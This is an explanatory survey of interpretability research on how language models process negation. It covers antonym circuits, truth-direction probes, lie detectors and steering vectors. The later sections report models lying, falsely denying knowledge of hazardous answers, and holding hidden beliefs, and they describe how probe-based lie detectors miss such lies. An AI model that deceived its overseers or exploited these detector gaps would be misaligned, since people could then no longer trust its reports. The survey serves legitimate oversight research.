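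Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer has the higher logit. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which adding "not" shifts the logit difference toward the correct answer, even if the wrong answer still has the higher logit. If the logit for "frog" exceeds the logit for "mammal" by 5 without "not" and by 1 with it, the model is sensitive to the negation but still answers the negated prompt incorrectly.

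| Model | Accuracy without "not" (%) | Accuracy with "not" (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

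The models almost always registered the negation, yet their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to attention heads in later layers that use a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian" regardless of "not". They tested this by letting each token, from a chosen layer onwards, attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. Accuracy rose in all six models, as the last column shows, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. These results are for the best layer in each model, chosen with the same prompts, so they may be slightly optimistic.

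Training checkpoints of OLMo 2 suggest that the shortcut develops early. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply near the start of training and then recovered to about half.

Zhou and colleagues looked for two mechanisms that could explain how Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produce correct answers. In suppression, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In construction, it forms a new representation of "not an amphibian", which promotes answers such as "mammal".

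By layer 4, the activation at "amphibian" showed almost perfectly whether "not" came before it. Attention heads around layer 14 of Llama then carried information to the end of the prompt, and disabling them sharply reduced accuracy. The logit lens converts the output of these heads directly into scores for vocabulary words, which helps interpret what they added. The output promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not near the ocean".

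A language model then checked the ten most promoted words at each layer from 10 to 18. In more than 80% of examples, at least one word was related to "not Y". In more than 30%, the lowest-scoring words included a word related to Y. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely mainly on construction.

These percentages are weak evidence of which mechanism is stronger, because an example counts even if only one of many words is related, and the number of recognisable words does not measure how much each mechanism changes the answer. In Gemma, resetting the 256 neurons to the values they had for the plain question affected the suppressed answer more than the promoted one.

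### Why the two accounts differ

The tasks probably explain much of the difference in emphasis. "Not a gas" leaves only a few states of matter, so "solid" and "liquid" are natural alternatives for a model to construct. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, which the model normally retrieves from its knowledge of Spain. To avoid answering "Madrid", the model has to interrupt that retrieval or override its result. Nearly any other city is a correct answer, so the model has no particular alternative to construct.

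The two accounts also overlap more than their labels suggest. In both, early layers attach "not" to the phrase it modifies, middle layers carry that information to the end of the prompt, and the model makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The category information and favoured candidates that Yoon and colleagues describe are a form of construction, though one that depends little on the excluded answer.

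The two papers' explanations of failure are harder to reconcile. Disabling late attention corrected a substantial share of errors in the task about amphibians and gases, but removing what five heads retrieved about Spain had little effect on questions about capitals. The first intervention is larger, since it disables all attention after a certain layer while the second changes only five heads, and the papers analyse different models in most detail. Running both interventions on both sets of prompts in the same model would show whether the tasks explain the disagreement.

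A smaller case study suggests that an attention head's role in negation may depend on the text. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found the strongest effects of negation in a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small. Disabling these heads reduced the model's measured sensitivity to negation on the paper's own sentences but slightly increased it on an outside dataset.

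### "The opposite of" as a learned function

A request for an antonym specifies a word and a relation to apply to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the two separately. They approximated the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features interact when the model completes "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese.

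In all three languages, features for smallness became active at the word "small", and features for antonyms became active at the end of the prompt. Together they activated features for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the prompt. To test this, the researchers replaced the smallness features with features for heat. The model produced an antonym of "hot" in each language, even when the heat features came from an English prompt.

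They also suppressed the antonym features and activated features from a request for a synonym instead. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the right language. This fairly strong intervention worked only when the replacement features were about four times as active as usual.

The features for synonym and antonym requests do not point in opposite directions, even though the requests call for opposite results. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the model's activations. The dot products between the synonym and antonym encoders were all positive, and the lowest between decoders was only slightly negative. Reversing the antonym features would therefore not produce the synonym features.

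The traced circuit has a gap at the step from "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to act there by changing attention patterns, which the tracing method treats as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The exchange experiments are stronger evidence than the circuit diagram because they changed the actual model's answers.

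### One vector that requests an antonym

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, captured the request for an antonym in a single vector. They gave a model prompts that listed pairs of opposites and ended with a new word, and recorded each attention head's average output at the end of the prompt. They then shuffled the answers in the lists so that the pairs no longer showed any relation, and ran the model again. In these runs, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the unshuffled lists and measured how much this helped restore the right answer.

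In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the antonym function vector is the sum of the average outputs, on antonym prompts, of the ten attention heads that helped most across many tasks. Adding this vector to the activation of an unrelated prompt makes the model produce antonyms without any examples. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Even in a sentence that asked for a synonym, the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. These tests used only words for which GPT-J could already give the antonym after seeing ten examples.

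The method resembles the king–queen arithmetic, but the added vector cannot itself be the difference between a word and its opposite. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v turned every word into its antonym:

hot + v = cold

cold + v = hot

If adding the same vector v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot. Together these give hot + 2v = hot, so v must be zero. Todd and colleagues use antonyms as an example of a relation that adding a fixed vector to an embedding cannot represent.

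Reflection through a neutral point would pass this test because reflecting twice returns the original point. But reflecting x through r moves it by 2(r − x), which differs for each word, while a function vector adds the same step to every word. So the vector must trigger a computation in later layers that depends on the word. This is consistent with the results, since the vector worked well when the researchers added it in early or middle layers, and its effect dropped sharply in late layers, where little computation remains.

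*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the attention heads that function-vector methods select into "writers", which support the demonstrated answer, and "cancellers", which work against it. A group of cancellers from one task supported correct answers when the researchers transferred it to antonyms, so a head's effect on one relation does not determine its effect on another.

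### A possible sign change inside some heads

The computation that finds an antonym may still reverse part of a word's vector. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes attention heads that map words directly to their opposites. Each head multiplies the information it copies by a matrix. The paper applied these matrices to the embeddings of 108 common words and checked which of the 108 scored highest for each word. The best head in Pythia-1b, a small open model, gave the listed opposite the highest score for just over 60% of the words. Some of its apparent errors were reasonable, such as "soft" as the opposite of "loud". Visual inspection suggested that 11 of the 13 small models in the study had such heads.

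An eigenvalue describes how a matrix stretches or reverses vectors along one direction, and a value of −1 means reversal without a change in length. The largest eigenvalues of the antonym heads were close to −1. Hermann and colleagues proposed a form of negation that keeps a word's domain and reverses its value. In the toy space, a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1 could do this.

The comparison remains a hypothesis. An attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions was inconclusive. The matrices also convert between the vectors that represent input words and those that predict output words, so a negative eigenvalue does not necessarily reverse a word's meaning. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the head reverses only the directions that distinguish opposites and preserves what they share.

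### Does forbidding a concept make it more active?

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar effect in language models. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that name a topic X and say "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability that the next word would be X. Eight models showed rebound, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

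Their main measure depends heavily on the baseline:

rebound = log₂ p(X after some text) − average log₂ p(X after the longest texts)

The baseline prompts also contain the instruction not to mention X. A positive score therefore means X is more likely soon after the instruction than long after it. Language models tend to repeat recent words, so an instruction to mention X could also produce a positive score.

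Suppose the probability of "sheep" is 1/64 just after "do not mention sheep" and 1/1,024 after a long text. The rebound is 4 bits. It would still be 4 bits if the probability after "mention sheep" were 1/4, even though the prohibition would then have made the word sixteen times less likely. Mann and colleagues also use a neutral prompt without the instruction, but that prompt omits the forbidden word as well. Neither comparison separates the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it.

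They also disabled the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. Zhou and colleagues found shortcut heads around layer 17 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so the two effects could have a common source.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) included the missing comparison by testing three kinds of prompt across 17 concepts and 136 contexts, such as a description of an arctic environment. In that example, the model received an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or a prompt that left the bear out. Linear probes then estimated from the model's activations whether the concept was present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for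 Llama 3.1-8B at the tokens associated with each concept.

| Layer | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.816 | 0.883 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

Forbidden concepts were much easier to detect than unmentioned ones, but from layer 8 onwards they were slightly harder to detect than requested ones. The order was the same in Mistral and Gemma when the prompt described the forbidden concept instead of naming it. There were some exceptions in early layers, such as layer 3 of Llama, where the score at the last token was 0.667 for forbidden concepts and 0.366 for requested ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that the overall pattern does not support a strong white-bear effect.

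A high probe score is also unsurprising when the prompt names or describes the concept, because the model has to represent the instruction in order to follow it. A probe cannot show whether that representation makes the model more likely to break the instruction.

The outputs give little evidence that forbidding a concept makes a model write text closer to it. Texts written under the prohibition scored 0.285 for similarity in meaning to the forbidden concept, compared with 0.273 when the prompt did not mention it. But when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, the texts scored even higher for similarity to the original concept, at 0.297. The small increase therefore does not seem to come from forbidding that particular concept.

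When the prompt forbade a concept, none of the 375 outputs named it. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers excluded suppressed outputs that did name the concept. This condition has 33 fewer outputs than the conditions that did not forbid the concept, and if all 33 named it, the rate would be about 8%. When the prompt neither mentioned nor forbade the concept, the model named it in 10% of outputs.

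## Does a direction for truth survive the word "not"?

Researchers who want to detect lies from a language model's activations often look for a truth direction, a concept direction along which true statements score higher than false ones. Negation is a demanding test because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth value but leaves nearly all its words unchanged.

### How a probe learns to separate true from false

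Training a truth probe starts with a list of statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". The researchers run each statement through the model and record the activation h at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard linear probe:

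P(true) = σ( w·(h − μ) )

Here μ is the average activation in the training data, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones, while the language model stays unchanged. The trained w is the truth direction for that layer.

A mass-mean probe is simpler and sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that this gives reasonable accuracy, though less than a trained linear probe.

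The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

### Early probes failed on negated facts

A probe can do well on simple statements without measuring truth. "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text, so a probe that measured how closely the words are associated would give "Paris is in France" a high score. It would also give a high score to "Paris is not in France" and a low one to "Paris is not in Japan", and both scores would be wrong.

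In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether existing methods had this kind of problem. They trained small neural networks as probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30B, using statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of ordinary scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On negated statements about companies, accuracy was 43% to 56%.

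Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in their training data.

### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

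*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers a geometric explanation, which is that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. One direction in it, t_G, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains a negation. The other, t_P, depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. True affirmative statements and false negated ones lie toward one end of t_P, and false affirmative statements and true negated ones lie toward the other.

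The direction t_P tracks whether the statement would be true *without* the "not". For affirmative statements, this is the same as whether the statement is true, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions and uses a mixture of both.

To write this as a formula, let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

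h = μ + τg + τπp

where g is a vector along t_G and p is a vector along t_P. The average true activation minus the average false one is t_A = 2(g + p) for affirmative statements and t_N = 2(g − p) for negated ones. The sum t_A + t_N therefore points along g, and the difference t_A − t_N points along p.

Suppose μ = (0, 0), g = (1, 0) and p = (0, 1.5). Then a mass-mean probe fitted to affirmative statements is t_A = (2, 3).

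| Statement | True? | Activation | Score with t_A | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −1 |

The affirmative probe misclassifies both negated statements because p is longer than g. If they had the same length, both negated statements would score 0 and the probe could not separate them. If p were shorter, the probe would classify them correctly, but by a smaller margin than the affirmative statements.

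### Why a score of 0.079 means reversal

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) repeated this analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with each fact in four forms like those in the table. The results are for facts not used to fit the directions.

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Affirmative direction on affirmative facts (AUROC) | 0.981 |
| Affirmative direction on negated facts (AUROC) | 0.079 |
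| General direction on negated facts (AUROC) | 0.954 |
| Cosine between t_A and t_N | −0.415 |

An AUROC of 0.079 on negated facts means that the probe scored the false statement higher than the true one in about 92% of pairs. A probe that had learned nothing relevant to these facts would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so this one separates true from false negated statements well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.921 on negated facts but lower it to 0.019 on affirmative facts, so the reversal helps only if we already know which statements contain a negation.

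The general direction has an advantage in this comparison because fitting it requires examples of negated statements. Its score shows that one direction can work for both affirmative and negated statements, but not that affirmative examples are enough to find it.

The cosine also shows that "not" doesn't simply reflect the truth direction. A pure reflection would give a cosine of −1, which would make g zero and leave no general direction. If t_A and t_N are equally long, a cosine of −0.415 means that p is about 1.56 times as long as g, close to the ratio in the example.

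Vicidomini then pooled the differences between true and false versions of affirmative and negated facts, without labelling which were which, and computed the direction that accounted for most of their size. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The example gives the same result, because the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3) are largest along the second coordinate. A method that picks the direction of greatest difference between true and false statements can therefore find the polarity-sensitive direction instead of the general one. The paper covers 14 small models but reports the polarity test for only this one.

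### The reversal depends on the layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on both in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, t_G was dominant.

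Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. This agrees with the question-answering experiments, in which early layers attached "not" to the phrase it modifies and later layers used the result.

Choosing a later layer may not always solve the problem, however. Vicidomini found the reversal at layer 14 of a 28-layer model, but Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on negated facts even in the last nine of 60 layers. These studies used different models, facts and kinds of probe, so we cannot tell from them which difference determines where the reversal ends.

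### Polarity matters when two sentences describe the same event

A truth probe compares a statement with facts the model learned in training. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task in which the prompt supplies the facts. The model receives one or more assumptions and a claim, and answers T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, or U if the assumptions do not settle it. Given "John did not visit Rome", the correct answer is F for "John visited Rome" and U for "John visited Oslo". The "not" does not affect the second answer.

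Their hypothesis is that models compute two things. The first is a match m, which is 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. The second is relative polarity, the product of the assumption's polarity p₁ and the claim's polarity p₂, each 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The answer depends on

r = m × p₁ × p₂

with T for r = 1, F for r = −1 and U for r = 0. Two negated sentences about the same event therefore agree, since (−1)(−1) = 1.

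The researchers tested seven open models. Three were more than 85% accurate on all the basic tests, and the researchers examined two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, in detail. In prompts with three assumptions, they added or removed "not" in one assumption at a time. For Qwen, this changed the difference between the T and F logits by 14.29 on average when the edited assumption matched the claim, and by only 0.39 when it did not.

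To test whether the models compute these quantities internally, Doan and colleagues looked for parts of the activation that would have the predicted effect when copied from one prompt to another. When the events matched in both prompts, copying the part for relative polarity reversed the answer in more than 99% of cases where it should have. A separate part controlled whether the model treated the events as matching. When they started from a mismatched prompt, copying both parts produced the intended T or F in 63% to 98.5% of cases, compared with at most 12.5% for either part alone.

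The part for relative polarity was trained only on "did not", but it worked almost as well for "never" and "failed to". "Failed to" contains no negation word, so the models represent more than the presence of "not", which is all the classifier for CLIP's captions was trained to detect.

The evidence does not show that the models store relative polarity in a form that works in every context. Doan and colleagues copied the part of the activation that seems to carry relative polarity from a mismatched prompt into a matched one with the same relative polarity. The answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. The models may compute relative polarity only after they find a match, or represent it differently when there is no match. Even when the events match, this part of the activation could encode the decision between T and F rather than relative polarity.

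The formula does not cover all uses of negation. "No one visited Rome" rules out "John visited Rome", but the formula gives U because the subjects differ. A similar problem arises with ordinary factual statements such as "Paris is not in Japan". This is true because Paris is in France and a city is not in two countries, so a model has to use knowledge that two different events exclude each other. The hypothesis therefore cannot explain truth probes on its own.

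### What this means for lie detectors

Many lies are denials, such as an agent's false report that it did not delete a file. A detector trained only on affirmative statements could mark that report as honest and a true denial as a lie. Tests on only affirmative statements would not reveal the problem.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues trained a lie detector on simple affirmative and negated statements so that it would account for polarity. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which the language model itself produced lies or honest replies. Its accuracy was 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The remaining problems include longer contexts and statements that a model may treat as neither affirmative nor negated.

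Truth probes also fail when the task changes in other ways. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that required counting several cities, and probes trained on one arithmetic operation did poorly on problems with two or three operations. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction substantially.

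Researchers disagree about whether more varied training data can fix the failure of truth probes to transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, 2025) found that even mixtures of probes and tasks did not overcome it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on other types of truth, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. That second probe may not do as well on a kind of lie that was not in its training data.

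Balancing affirmative and negated examples also removes only one misleading correlation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including one trained on both polarities. Three of their tests separated truth from something that usually accompanies it: how likely a response is, whether it agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether it follows instructions. In the instruction test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to score "(13)" higher than "[11]". Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all of them.

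One way to limit the influence of a reply's wording is to ask the model afterwards whether it lied. *Did you lie?* (2026) trains a probe on the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to this question. The training examples include honest replies, lies the model then admits and lies it then denies. Because "no" can follow either an honest reply or a lie, the probe cannot rely on that word alone. However, this probe and the other activation-based detector in the study did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie.

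False claims of ignorance are especially hard to detect, because "I do not know the answer" can be either honest or a lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though they had been shown to know them. An existing probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these replies, meaning it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. This looks like the reversal on negated facts, but nobody has shown that the polarity-sensitive direction causes it. A probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the replies well, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

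Al Zami and colleagues also built directions from activations recorded while models played deceptive and honest characters. One of these, based on characters who denied knowing things, flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether true or false. To remove the effect of wording, the researchers wrote the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then compared the two. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors the researchers compared caught as many as half of the lies in any model.

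## Is subtracting a steering vector the reverse of adding it?

Subtracting a steering vector does not necessarily reverse the effect of adding it. A steering vector is a concept direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, whereas a truth probe only reads the activations. Adding and subtracting a vector v are symmetric at the layer where the change is made, because h + v and h − v lie equally far from the activation h on opposite sides. But the effect on behaviour also depends on what the vector contains and how later layers respond. If adding a vector makes a chatbot flatter its users more, subtracting it may therefore not make the chatbot flatter them less.

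### Contrastive activation addition

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested it on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows a given behaviour. For each question x, they ran the model once with the answer that shows the behaviour, y₊, and once with the other answer, y₋. They recorded the activation a at one layer, at the position of the answer. The steering vector is the average difference over the dataset D:

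v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) ]

To steer the model, they replaced the activation h at that layer with h + λv. A positive multiplier λ should produce more of the behaviour and a negative one less.

Averaging the activation differences across pairs cancels those that vary at random but keeps every consistent one. The topic cancels because both activations in a pair come from the same question. Tan and colleagues also randomised which letter marked the behaviour, so that the steering vector v would not encode "A rather than B". But suppose the flattering answers in a dataset also tend to be warmer. Then v is roughly f + w, flattery plus warmth, and subtracting v makes the model colder as well as less flattering.

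### The negative points toward the contrast set

If μ₊ is the average activation on examples of the behaviour and μ₋ is the average on the contrast examples, then the steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋ and its negative is −v = μ₋ − μ₊. The negative vector therefore points from the examples of the behaviour toward whatever contrast examples the researcher chose.

A simplified language model that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) study in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* makes this easy to calculate. Its vocabulary has nine letters in three groups: lowercase, uppercase and Greek. Each letter is more likely to follow text from its own group. If the model has learned these probabilities perfectly, steering with strength α changes the logit of letter z after text c to

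log p(z|c) + αM(z)

where M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the contrast examples.

Suppose each letter is four times as likely after text from its own group. The table gives the probability that the next letter after some lowercase text belongs to each group. The positive examples are lowercase throughout, and α is 1 or −1.

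| Steering | Lowercase | Uppercase | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Add v, uppercase contrast set | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Add v, mixed contrast set | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Subtract v, uppercase contrast set | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Subtract v, mixed contrast set | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Subtracting v turns lowercase into uppercase when the contrast examples are uppercase, but favours uppercase and Greek equally when the contrast set is half of each. Adding v gives almost the same result with either contrast set, so a researcher who tests only addition would not notice the difference.

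Real contrast sets vary in the same way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used either text that expresses the opposite concept or text the model generated from an empty prompt. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used negative prompts meant to produce "opposite or neutral behavior". A vector made from such a mixture points partly away from the opposite and partly away from neutral, so it has no well-defined reverse.

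### Evidence for rough symmetry

For a small step, there is a general reason to expect subtraction to reverse addition. If the behaviour changes smoothly with α, the change is approximately

gα + ½cα²

where g is the slope at α = 0 and c is the curvature. The first term changes sign with α and the second does not. When α is small, α² is much smaller, so the first term usually dominates.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models from three families with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, using multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, which none of the vectors targeted, so any change was a side effect. Reversing the multiplier's sign roughly reversed several of these side effects, although some changed by different amounts in the two directions.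 Li and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the steering vectors and a direction that controls refusal. This would explain the rough symmetry, because the overlap changes sign when the vector does.

However, their main statistic cannot test symmetry, because it is the difference between the compliance rates at 1.5 and −1.5, divided by 3. A vector that raises compliance by 30 points when added and has no effect when subtracted gets the same score as one that raises it by 15 points when added and lowers it by 15 when subtracted.

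*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides some further support. Steering sometimes produced unintended gains on other measures, and reversing the direction removed or reversed them. If disturbing the model in any direction had caused the gains, the reversed vector should have produced them too.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Averages over a dataset can hide large differences between inputs, so Tan and colleagues measured each input separately. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiplier, they recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a line to the seven values and used its slope as a measure of steerability. For several of the 40 datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, so the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on them.

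On an input with a negative slope, adding the vector reduces the behaviour and subtracting it increases the behaviour. The two effects may still mirror each other, so a negative slope doesn't show that addition and subtraction are asymmetric. In practice, though, a developer who subtracts a vector to suppress a behaviour will increase it for some users.

The answer format explains part of the variation. Some datasets were easier to steer when "A" marked the behaviour and others when "B" did, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters. Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" had a similar effect. Balancing the examples can keep a preference for one letter out of the vector without making the model equally responsive to both letters.

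Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat to look for properties of the training activations that predict such failures. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which represents both poorly because its cosine with each is only 0.32. Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of activations separated well along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours badly.

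Bas and Novak, however, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured separation by the size of the average difference, which does not account for how widely individual activations scatter, and they scored open-ended replies instead of multiple-choice answers, so the two results may not conflict.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some unpredictability in steering is unavoidable. A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must represent some of them with overlapping directions. For any one input, the ideal step leads from its current activation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. A steering vector made from many inputs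 deviates from this step, and the deviation can contain other concepts that help or hinder the target. According to their theory, a researcher can estimate the size of the deviation but not whether it will help. Their experiments on 100 concepts were consistent with this theory but do not rule out other explanations.

Steering effects between pairs of behaviours can also have unexpected signs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour changes another. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between the two steering vectors cannot predict this difference, because it is the same in both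 directions.

### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

Some steering vectors detect a concept well, but for most inputs, adding them makes the model express the concept less. Text that expresses the concept has a higher dot product with these vectors than text that does not. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) call them inverted steering vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They computed mean differences from the outputs of individual attention heads in three models, for five concepts.

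Inverted steering vectors, which suppress a concept when added, are still roughly reversible. Torop and colleagues required the concept score to fall fairly steadily as the multiplier rose from negative to positive, so subtracting an inverted vector promotes the concept. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily promote it when added.

Torop and colleagues found a way to identify inverted vectors without generating text. They steer one head and examine later heads that also detect the concept. With an ordinary vector, these later heads respond as if the concept were present, but with an inverted one they respond as if it were absent. An existing method steers the heads that best detect a concept, and choosing the sign by this test improved its results in 27 of 30 experiments, with gains of 0.9% to 138%. The researchers treat the later heads' response as a symptom of inversion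 and do not claim it explains the cause.

### When adding and subtracting do the same damage

Flipping the sign does not always fix the problem. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition to make three models more positive, less sycophantic, less toxic and more likely to refuse harmful requests. They report that the vector had the wrong sign in most layers for sycophancy in all three models, refusal in two and toxicity in one, which is half of the twelve model-task combinations.

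The paper's test for a wrong sign may exaggerate the problem. It takes the probability that the reply begins with a desired word, such as "I" for "I can't help with that", subtracts the probability of an undesired one, and counts a negative result as a reversal. As the paper defines it, this score does not subtract the model's score without steering, so a model that already gives the undesired word a higher probability can appear reversed whatever the vector does. Random directions also gave negative scores on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. Some of the wrong-signed averages were tiny, such as −0.006 for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B.

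The models' full replies are better evidence. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests when Azizi and colleagues added or subtracted a vector meant to increase refusal.

| Model and layer | No steering (%) | Vector added (%) | Vector subtracted (%) | Corrected vector added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 78 | 44 | 68 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 | 62 | 24 | 38 | 74–76 |

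Adding and subtracting the vector both made the models refuse less. Qwen's two refusal rates with steering average 56%, which is 22 points below its unsteered rate, and each is 12 points from that average. Llama's two rates average 31 points below its unsteered rate, and each is 7 points from their average. In both models, the drop shared by adding and subtracting is therefore larger than the part of the effect that reverses.

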